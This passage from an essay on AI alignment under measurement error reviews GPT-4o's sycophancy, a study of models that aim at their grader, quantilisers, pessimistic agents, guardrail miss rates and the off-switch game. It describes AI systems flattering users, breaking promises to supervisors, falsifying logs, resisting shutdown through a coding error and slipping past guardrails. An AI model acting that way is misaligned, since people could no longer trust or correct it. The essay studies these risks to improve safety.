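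In a less extreme case, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It first explained, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a more specific explanation, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

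An informative reward can still lead a system to favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 1. If the developer adds the thumbs score with a weight of 0.4, the honest answer wins by 1.08 to 1.00. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.20 to 1.12. OpenAI's account is plausible, but it comes from the company itself and doesn't establish how much each signal contributed to the change. It also leaves open whether users rated flattery too highly by mistake or really did prefer it at the time.

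### When the system changes the person

A system can also change what people want, which Großmann calls performative target shift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models this by letting a person's reward function vary over time, partly in response to what the AI does. Two versions of the same person can then give the same event different scores, and a designer must decide which score counts.

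A hospital assistant could talk Mr. Benjamin out of wanting to smoke, or it could make him so attached to its company that he stops calling his friends. He would object to either beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. A rule that counts only his earlier preferences forbids both actions, while one that counts only his later preferences allows both and gives the assistant a reason to look for whatever he can most easily be brought to like. Neither rule allows the first action and forbids the second, as most people would want.

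The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases. Each one either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that existing training methods may reward questionable influence without anyone intending it.

### Models that aim at the grader

A system that can work out how its grader judges doesn't need trial and error to find the grader's mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how far models do this. A model that serves the developers and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader.

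In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader favours one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader favours, the model is *reward-seeking*. The documents had to describe a disagreement between the grader and leadership because models otherwise tended to assume that everyone agreed with the grader.

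The researchers first tried this on models they had trained to please a particular party, and the method usually identified that party. It did worse with a model trained to please users, which on average leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed, while its choices between other parties changed much less.

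They also tested honesty. In one task the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can then finish the job only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, produced a similar pattern. Other researchers had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and this version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original. On one feature of coding style, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 points.

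The late model is a worrying case for a design that depends on measurement. If it believed that the tests reward honesty, it might be honest in nearly all of them, and its developers would have little reason to doubt either the model or the grader. But wherever it believed that the grader rewarded something else, it would usually do that instead. A grader's average error is therefore a poor predictor of how such a model will behave, because the model can act on the particular errors it knows about.

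The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues had to refine the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could just mean the documents were poor. They avoided telling models in the prompt what the grader wanted, partly because a capable model can recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. They are unsure whether the method will keep working on future models, which may detect that someone has altered their beliefs.

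## Which proposals survive realistic error?

A design survives realistic error if it still behaves well with the measurements people can make today. To judge that, we need to know how accurate the measurements must be, which kinds of error would make the design fail, whether anyone has proved a limit on the harm those errors can cause, and whether real surveys, raters and classifiers meet the proof's assumptions.

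### Picking the highest reading

A direct maximiser chooses whatever scores highest. It tolerates a lot of random noise, which Kwa and colleagues proved for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. It tolerates very little systematic error, because a long search tends to find the options that the score overrates. In practice, systematic errors include raters favouring a confident tone and scores leaving things out. A hospital could probably let a maximiser choose among ten care plans that doctors wrote, but not among every plan a computer could invent.

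Maximising a reward inferred from behaviour also requires the right discount factor. A later worst-case result by Skalse and Abate shows that a nearly right factor may not give nearly right results, although *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presumed that it would.

One repair is to lower uncertain readings before choosing. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, and proves a limit on how far that answer is likely to fall short of the best one. The two care plans discussed earlier had readings of 3 and 1.5, with standard errors of 2 and 0.5. Subtracting two standard errors leaves –1 and 0.5, so the second plan again ranks higher. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty that should be small for typical answers and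 large for unusual ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why combining several reward models reduces reward hacking.

These methods help with errors that show up as uncertainty, but not with a mistake all the raters share, because several reward models trained on the same ratings will probably agree on it.

### Sampling from the top tenth

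Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in a paper for a 2016 workshop as an alternative to searching for the best option. It starts from a *trusted distribution*, such as the care plans that experienced nurses write, weighted by how often they write each one. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. When *q* is 1, it imitates the nurses, and as *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to plans a nurse might write.

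The bound on its risk takes two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Throwing away everything outside the top fraction makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that the score fails to count, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

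expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

If one in 10,000 nurses' plans would kill the patient and *q* is 0.1, the quantiliser's plan kills the patient at most one time in 1,000. The proof requires no assumption about the score, so the bound would hold even if the scoring program gave its highest marks to the deadliest plans. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, no other strategy that limits harm in this way does better.

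Quantilising helps in the earlier example, where one reading in 100 was enormous and meaningless and a maximiser choosing among 1,000 plans did about as well as picking at random. A quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 picks a plan with a faulty reading only a tenth of the time. Its other picks have an average true value of 1.80, so it averages 1.62. With *q* at 0.01, plans with faulty readings fill the whole top fraction and the average falls to 0. So *q* has to be well above the share of faulty readings, which the designer may not know. Everitt and colleagues left open how a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold as it goes.

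A smaller *q* raises the average score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose scores follow a standard bell curve across the nurses' plans, and costs that the score leaves out average 0.1 per plan:

| q | Average score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.1 | –0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | –7.33 |

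The loss in performance can be large. With exact readings, the best of 10,000 plans would average 3.85. If only one nurse in a million would think of a plan that solves the problem, *q* must be about one in a million. The bound then multiplies a risk of 1 in 10,000 by a million, which gives 100, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says weaker optimisation probably isn't worth the significant loss in performance. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans, since training that ignores later outcomes doesn't reward elaborate schemes. But this limit wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering someone in its next reply.

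The bound also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Suppose the lower-scoring half of the nurses' plans each have a hidden benefit of 100, because those nurses spend time talking to patients, and the higher-scoring half each have a hidden harm of 100. The nurses' average hidden effect is zero, but a quantiliser with *q* at 0.5 or below always picks a plan with a hidden harm of 100.

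Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, the program received a flawed score. The hopping robot, for example, got points for leaning forward, and a maximiser learned to lean forward and fall over. Quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in hopping, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. These results suggest that a quantiliser is much safer than a maximiser, but that a hospital with good nurses to copy may gain little from using one.

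### Where does a trusted distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. It then raises the question of where such a heap would come from. For routine work, the hospital could use its own records of care plans and measure how often the plans went wrong, though confirming a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of records. For less routine work, the hospital would probably train a model to imitate its nurses, which would only approximate them.

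*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows a weakness in the common safeguard of penalising a system for diverging from an imitation of people. In a new situation, a careful imitator gives a small probability to simple behaviours that people would never choose, because it can't rule them out. A system that optimises can then adopt one of these behaviours while diverging little from the imitation. The paper proves that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy can get close to the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitation. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

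In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A silent student counted as neutral, which earned the teacher half the maximum reward, so the teacher learned to say nothing. The trained teacher's total divergence from the original model was at most 10 nats, enough to make something with a probability of 1 in 22,000 almost certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better about 85% of the time.

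A quantiliser built on an imitation inherits this problem. If nurses would never do something but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 may do it 1 time in 100.

Repeated decisions also weaken the bound, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and nurses take each one 1% of the time, so the chance of all three is one in a million. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately can make every step ten times as likely, which raises the chance of disaster to one in 1,000. If it instead chooses among whole three-step plans, the chance is at most one in 100,000. But the hospital then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is harder to obtain.

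### Planning for the worst plausible world

A *pessimistic agent* keeps its goal but judges each plan by its worst plausible result. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world and selects the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It hands a decision to a human mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every plan might end in zero reward.

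The safety proof needs no definition of harm. Take any event that has never happened in the agent's history, such as the agent switching off a ventilator. One possible world is exactly like the real one except that all reward stops forever once a ventilator goes off. Past data can't count against this world, since no ventilator has gone off. If β is high enough, the agent has to plan for it, so it either does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most:

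(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially assigned to the true world, and *c* is how probable the no-reward world was by comparison. If both are 1 in 1,000, a bound of 1% requires β to be 0.99999999, so the agent has to plan for almost every world it considers possible. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise *w* considerably.

Pessimism works well against some kinds of tampering. If the mentor has never edited a patient's comfort rating, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do it. But the theorem doesn't cover harms already in the agent's history, so a single accidental overdose by the mentor removes the protection against overdoses. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events.

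Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its requests for help become rare, but they don't say how long this takes. Nobody can compute the agent's choices except for very simple sets of possible worlds. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 finding that extreme pessimism, in which a learner always plans for the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

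Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to imitation. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If nurses never do something, and the true model of them is among the plausible ones, the imitator never does it either. Staying close to this imitator is then at least as safe as staying close to the nurses. Such an imitator would repair the trusted distribution, but nobody yet has a practical way to build one.

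### A hundred harmful proposals

A guardrail faces a different kind of arithmetic, because it has to be right every time. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful proposals, and an agent makes 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 1%, the guardrail could miss only about one harmful proposal in 10,000. The classifier discussed earlier missed 15% in its easier test. At that rate, with just five harmful proposals, at least one would more likely than not get through.

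Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the 100 proposals are all versions of the same plan, the guardrail may catch all of them or none. With a 1% miss rate, the chance that any get through is then only 1%, but if one does, so do the other 99. Correlated misses are therefore safer than independent ones when a single action would be fatal, but more dangerous when harm takes many actions, as with the sabotage in Buhl and colleagues' safety case. An agent that varies its plans may also find a kind of harm that the guardrail doesn't recognise, and the miss rate on its later proposals could then be close to 100%.

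If developers train a second guardrail on the same labelled examples as the first, it may miss most of the same cases and so add little protection.

The hospital could suspend the agent the first time the guardrail blocks something. Later attempts would then hardly matter, because the guardrail would have a 99% chance of stopping a harmful agent at its first harmful proposal. But the classifier also flags 9% of harmless actions, so an agent that proposed only harmless actions would be suspended after about 11 of them on average. A nurse would have to review each block, so the hospital would again depend on her judgement.

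False alarms disrupt harmless work even without suspensions. At a false-alarm rate of 9% per action, a harmless ten-step task finishes without a block only 39% of the time. A more cautious guardrail misses fewer harmful actions but blocks more harmless ones. The same trade-off limits the harm bound that Bengio and colleagues proved.

A guardrail is therefore most useful around an agent that rarely proposes harmful actions. If the agent proposes one a year, even a guardrail that misses 15% of harmful actions prevents most of the damage.

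### When is it worth asking a person?

An AI system could also leave the decision to someone who knows better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as an assistance game. A robot that is unsure what a person wants can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and –10 with probability 0.4, and that she makes the wrong decision at rate *e*. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

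acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (–10) = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (–10) × e = 6 − 10e

If the person judging the action never makes mistakes, deferring to her is worth 6. Deferring beats acting as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person who knows what she wants, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

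The more confident the robot is, the less human error it should tolerate. With these payoffs, a robot that gives an action a probability *p* above one half of being good should defer only if *e* is below 1 − *p*. The raters who compared chatbot answers three days apart were wrong perhaps 20% of the time, so a robot that was 60% sure should defer to them, but one that was 90% sure should act without asking. Acting without asking is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the rule relies on the robot's estimates of its own accuracy and the human's, so a robot that is wrongly 99% sure will ignore even an excellent doctor.

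The kind of human error matters too. *The Off-Switch Game* models a fallible person much as the Bradley–Terry model would, so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If she is right four times in five when 10 points are at stake, she is right 1,024 times in 1,025 when 50 are. A shared misconception may not follow this pattern. For example, nurses who don't regard nicotine withdrawal as harm may be just as wrong about a severe case as about a mild one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the game in a way that relaxes the original model of human error.

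Asking also takes time. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1 point, deferring is worth 5 − 10e and the tolerable error rate falls from 40% to 30%. If the delay reduces the payoff by 4 points, the robot gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge.

### A sign error and a missing fact

The robot's willingness to defer also depends on its code. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works through a case in which a programmer may have typed a plus instead of a minus. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the code has 2 + 52θ instead, in which case the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

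Both of those numbers are more than 1, so nothing the person tells the faulty robot about θ changes its choice. It has no reason to obey an order to shut down either. A loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the expected value by 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

If the robot is hard-coded to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. The outcome is worth 1 when the code is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. This approach fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch is available. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can make even a working robot switch itself off. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned works only if avoiding the switch lowers its reward. Carey concludes that designers should want shutdown to rely on one small,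 verified piece of code, not on the whole reward function being right.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

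| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | –5 |
| Version 2.0 | –1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which averages (–1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even if she is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly her goals, it should sometimes act without asking her.

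Garber and colleagues prove that the obvious remedies can make the assistant defer less often. These include giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, and adding a limited channel between them. But if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her without losing anything. A hospital agent that has read ten years of records may have observed more than a nurse can take in during a shift.

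### Where no verdict is possible

Debate needs judges whose errors are either random or rare on the questions that debaters steer them towards. The proofs hold under that kind of assumption, and people can meet it when a dispute comes down to a question as simple as whether 51 is prime. They don't yet meet it on unfamiliar science, where human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. Whether debate survives realistic error in factual disputes therefore depends on how simple the final question is.

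There is no *error model* for a dispute about whether craving outweighs a slower recovery. An error model describes how far a verdict can be from the truth, and how often. A high error rate would count against using debate here, but without an error model no one can calculate the rate.

Idealised deliberation has the same gap, although one way of combining people's wishes, variance normalisation, can be assessed. It fails because misreading a single person out of eight billion can decide the outcome.

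The machine-ethics programs are easier to settle, since a hospital could run the two-nurse test suggested earlier for MedEthEx.

| Design | What breaks it | Proved bound | Do real instruments meet it? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct maximiser | Systematic or heavy-tailed error, omitted values | Only for light-tailed, independent error | Not under a hard search | Fails when it searches widely, because it finds the score's mistakes |
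| Maximiser of a reward inferred from behaviour | A wrong model of the person | Mostly worst-case results, which count against it | Only where the model is well tested | No general guarantee, because a small modelling error can cause a large reward error |
| Quantiliser | A bad trusted distribution, hidden benefits, repeated choices | Cost at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's | Yes for routine work with good records | Survives with modest performance, because the bound holds however wrong the score is |
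| Pessimistic agent | A true world missing from its beliefs, harms with a precedent | Yes, for unprecedented events | Nobody can run the full version | Survives only on paper, because it is too hard to compute |
| Guardrail | Repeated attempts, shared blind spots | Yes, if the true theory is on its list | No, with misses of 15% or more | Fails alone against a persistent agent, but helps around a mostly harmless one |
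| Deference | Overconfidence, bugs, facts the person lacks | Yes, for a rational and informed person | Often, if the system is unsure | Survives for an unsure system that shares what it knows, with a hard-coded switch in case of bugs |
| Debate about facts | Errors that judges share | Yes, if judges' errors are limited | For simple final questions | Survives where the last step is easy to check |
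| Debate about welfare | Unknown | None that covers it | Nobody can tell | No verdict, because there are no known answers to score judges against |
| Idealised deliberation | Unknown | None | No instrument exists | No verdict, because there is no error model |
| Scores that a user types in | One point on a short scale, in close cases | None | Untested | No verdict yet, but a cheap test would give one |

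## How should one argue for a design whose measurement is missing?

Several designs in that table got no verdict because nobody knows how wrong their measurements would be. Researchers can still do useful work on them. Physicists learned a great deal by working out how things fall without air resistance and adding it later. This misled nobody because everybody knew it had been left out, but readers of an alignment proposal often can't tell that the measurement is missing.

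### What a perfect oracle is good for

One argument for conditional work is that it allows a division of labour. Few people can both prove theorems about debate and tell whether a patient in withdrawal is thinking clearly, and neither kind of expert should have to wait for the other.

Assuming a perfect oracle also lets designers find some flaws without running a survey. Cederborg showed that variance normalisation can let one man overrule eight billion others even if the AI knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so better surveys could not have fixed that design.

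Paul Christiano describes a similar routine in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of an algorithm that might produce an aligned system, then looks for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm. This is quick because most ideas fail before anyone writes code, though it may also reject ideas that would have worked. "The nurse's score was wrong" is a very plausible story, and bracketing the measurement problem means agreeing not to count it for now.

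*Unbounded analysis*, an article from Arbital, defends asking how a program could solve a problem with unlimited computing power before worrying about real computers. Its main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly argued that there was a man inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each move doesn't follow necessarily from the last one as it does in arithmetic. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal sequence of moves. He understood what kind of work a chess program had to do, which Poe hadn't, even though no computer could run his program and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

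*Unbounded analysis* allows unlimited computing power but rules out any unexplained "Oracle of Move Goodness", so it is closer to an argument against assuming a welfare oracle than a defence of it. It imagines a programmer who writes the code that displays the board and reads in the moves, uses random numbers for how good each move is, and then discovers that he has no idea how to write that part. An author can hide the same gap by using a symbol in a formula for whatever he can't calculate. One warning sign, according to the article, is that the paper was very easy to write.

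Shannon did not need an oracle because the rules of chess define checkmate, so a long enough search reveals how good any move is. No such rule defines when Mr. Benjamin has won. Christiano's formalisation of indirect normativity roughly passes this test because it specifies a computation, however absurdly large. A design that tells the AI to "maximise welfare, W" without explaining how to compute W fails it.

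Chess also suggests a better defence of bracketing. Real programs can't search to the end of the game, so they stop after some number of moves and score the position, for instance by counting pieces. Alpha-beta pruning, one of the insights that came between Shannon and Deep Blue, skips lines of play that can't change the decision. The program still chooses a move that scores as well as the one a full search to the same depth would have found. This is true whether the scoring is good or bad, so the inventors could safely leave scoring to somebody else. The quantiliser's bound on hidden costs likewise holds whether the measurement is good or bad, unlike a proof that a system behaves well when its welfare readings are perfect.

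### Leaving something out and making something up

In *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987), the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes *abstraction*, which leaves out something true of a case, from *idealisation*, which assumes something false of it. All reasoning involves abstraction. A theorem about debate that doesn't mention the judge's age applies to judges of any age, but if it also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, it applies to no real judge. O'Neill objects that philosophers pass off idealisation as abstraction, so that a theory about perfectly rational and independent people seems to cover everybody.

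The conditional "If the judge never errs, honesty is the best strategy" can be true even though every judge errs. It becomes an idealisation when someone drops the "if" or uses the result to choose a system for a ward with judges who err.

Scientists often assume things they know to be false, and Michael Weisberg sorts their reasons in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). A *Galilean* idealisation makes a problem simple enough to solve, and the scientist expects to remove it as methods improve. A *minimalist* one includes only the factors that make the main difference, and it can be permanent. In *multiple-models* idealisation, scientists use several incompatible models, as weather forecasters do, because no single model does everything they need.

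Assuming a perfect welfare oracle is hard to defend as a minimalist idealization, which leaves out only minor factors, because measurement error is one of the main reasons these systems go wrong. That leaves defending it as a Galilean idealization, a false assumption made to simplify the problem and meant to be removed later. Research on debate has partly done this. Newer protocols don't need an honest debater with unlimited computing power, but they still need someone to say how often the judge is wrong.

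### When moving towards the ideal makes things worse

A proof that a design is safe with perfect measurements doesn't show that it is nearly safe with good ones, or that improving its other parts can only help. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). When one condition for the best possible outcome can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

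Suppose a monopoly makes paint for $20 a tin, and each tin does $40 of damage to a river that nobody pays for. Customers buy Q tins when the price is 100 − Q dollars. Once we subtract the costs of production and pollution, the total benefit to society is:

40Q − Q²/2

The monopoly makes the most profit by selling 40 tins at $60. The benefit is then $800, which happens to be the highest possible. Competition is one of the textbook conditions for an efficient market, so a reformer breaks up the monopoly. The price falls to $20, customers buy 80 tins, and the benefit falls to zero. Competition would have helped if the producers had been paying for the damage.

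The hospital's care plans show the same pattern. With perfect readings, picking the best of 1,000 plans beats a quantiliser that samples from the top tenth, by 3.24 to 1.75 on average. With one enormous fault in every 100 readings, the quantiliser wins by 1.62 to about 0. A researcher who ranked the two designs by their performance with a perfect oracle would have kept the wrong one. The oracle test works well for ruling out designs that do something terrible even with perfect readings, but it is a poor way to rank the rest.

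Partial improvements are safe when the faulty part doesn't interact with the others. For example, the best rule for setting the drip that controls blood pressure is the same however noisy the sensor is. But a designer who relies on such independence has to show that it exists.

Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton (2020) make a similar argument in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. Researchers on algorithmic fairness often imagine a just world in which some statistic is equal across groups, treat any gap in the real statistic as the injustice, and have an algorithm shrink it. Fazelpour and Lipton compare this with "ideal theory" in political philosophy, which starts from a perfectly just society. They argue that this approach can overlook some injustices and misdescribe others, gives too little guidance about what to do, and doesn't settle who is responsible for doing it. For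 example, a clinic that offers follow-up visits to 30% of one group and 20% of another can close the gap by cutting the first group to 20%, without helping anyone.

An oracle assumption can easily lead to the same mistakes. It describes a world in which the incident log is accurate, but doesn't explain why nurses leave nicotine withdrawal out of the log or whose job it is to change that.

Defenders of ideal theory have a reply that predates the dispute about algorithms. John Rawls thought that people need a picture of a just society to know what their reforms are for. Amartya Sen objected that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), John Simmons answers that comparing heights isn't enough for someone who wants to reach the highest peak, because the higher of two nearby mountains may not be on the way there.

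Simmons's point holds for measurement. A hospital could spend years making its comfort survey more reliable, only to learn that any system that maximises comfort keeps patients sedated. It could have found this out much sooner by assuming a perfect comfort reading. But Fazelpour and Lipton are right that the ideal case doesn't tell the hospital what to do next. The people who build the survey need to know how accurate it has to be and which errors matter most. A proof that covers only perfect readings doesn't tell them this, so the most useful thing a conditional proof can give them is an error tolerance.

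### Two assumptions, read closely

In 2018, Leike and colleagues described their approach as agnostic about ethics, users' preferences and the legal framework, "provided we can supply enough feedback". Researchers can therefore study how machines learn from feedback without first settling ethics. This is reasonable, since the same algorithm could learn from a utilitarian's ratings or a Kantian's.

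The word "enough" is weak because it suggests only an amount. More ratings don't correct a mistake that raters share, so the condition has to cover the kind of feedback as well as the amount. The paper separately assumes that a system can learn what users intend with sufficient accuracy, which is closer to what the argument needs. But a hospital that has collected plenty of ratings can't conclude from the sentence that its assistant is neutral between moral views, because the hospital chose the raters and smokers might have rated differently.

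The other assumption, which Smart and colleagues quote, comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) and begins "No need to solve human values." The paper tests whether a strong model trained on a weak model's flawed labels can outperform the weak model, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than they are.

The full passage is much narrower than the dismissal of the whole measurement problem that those words suggest on their own. It concerns a superhuman *researcher* model, aligned well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes", and the only assumption is that the hard questions about values and how to combine them don't have to be answered first. That is plausible, because people who will never agree on how to weigh Ann's wishes against Bob's can agree that an AI system shouldn't seize a data centre.

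The assumption doesn't justify calling such a model aligned with human values, or putting it in charge of Mr. Benjamin's care. It also doesn't remove the need for measurement, because somebody still has to recognise a catastrophe as it develops, and faked research results may not look like one. The experiments give some reason for caution, since the strong models closed much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer than on ordinary language tasks. Predicting preferences is the task closest to measuring what people want.

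Smart and colleagues worry that if researchers keep putting off questions about values, today's habits will become standard practice. This criticism is fair to the field but less fair to these two papers, because a reader can at least find the assumption in them and dispute it. Burns and colleagues' version of the assumption is easier to dispute because it specifies the kind of system and outcome.

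### Writing the condition down

Engineers use a format called a *safety case* for this, and Buhl and colleagues used it for debate. It starts with a main claim, such as "this reactor will not release dangerous radiation", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or a stated assumption. A reviewer can then ask who checked each assumption and what happens if it is false.

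A safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on what it reveals. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards marked "open".

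A full safety case is also far too long for an ordinary research paper. A paper that brackets the measurement problem could instead include five short entries:

- **Quantity:** what the system is meant to serve or avoid, defined closely enough that two people could disagree about a case.
- **Source:** who or what supplies the readings.
- **Tolerance:** the largest error, of each kind, under which the claim still holds.
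- **Evidence:** the reasons for thinking that a real instrument can be that accurate, or a plain "none".
- **Fallback:** what happens if it can't.

The tolerance is the hardest entry to fill in, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Bengio and colleagues similarly list what their theorem about honest predictors doesn't cover.

To see how much difference this makes, take an invented claim from a company that sells guardrails to hospitals: "Our guardrail keeps the risk that the agent seriously injures a patient below 1% a year." With the five entries, and with the test results reported earlier for Llama-Guard-3-8B standing in for the company's own, it might read:

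> The guardrail is meant to prevent serious physical injury, as judged by two doctors who review the case. A classifier trained on ward incident reports estimates whether an action would cause such an injury. If the agent proposes five seriously harmful actions a year, and the misses are independent, the yearly risk that at least one gets through stays below 1% only if the classifier misses no more than one harmful action in 500. We have no evidence that it can do this. In tests it missed 15% of violations in one set and 46% in another, which would put the yearly risk between 56% and 95%. Until it improves, a nurse must approve every change of dose.

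The company's sales team won't like this version, but a hospital could use it because it shows that the nurse is doing most of the work.

### How a condition disappears

Conditions that researchers state carefully can get lost before a product reaches the public. In October 2024 the European Parliament and Anthropic announced a tool called Archibot, or "Ask the EP Archives", which uses Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions about more than two million historical documents. Smart and colleagues write that the Parliament based its choice on Anthropic's claim that its training method, Constitutional AI, is value-aligned.

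Smart and colleagues' source is *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They credit it to Kris Shrishak, who is also one of their co-authors, so the two accounts aren't independent. The piece quotes documents that the Parliament released on request. In one passage, the Parliament's Archives Unit writes that the "AI Constitutional approach" ensures that answers respect the values of the United Nations' human rights declaration. In another, it relies on the same approach to prevent the processing of personal data.

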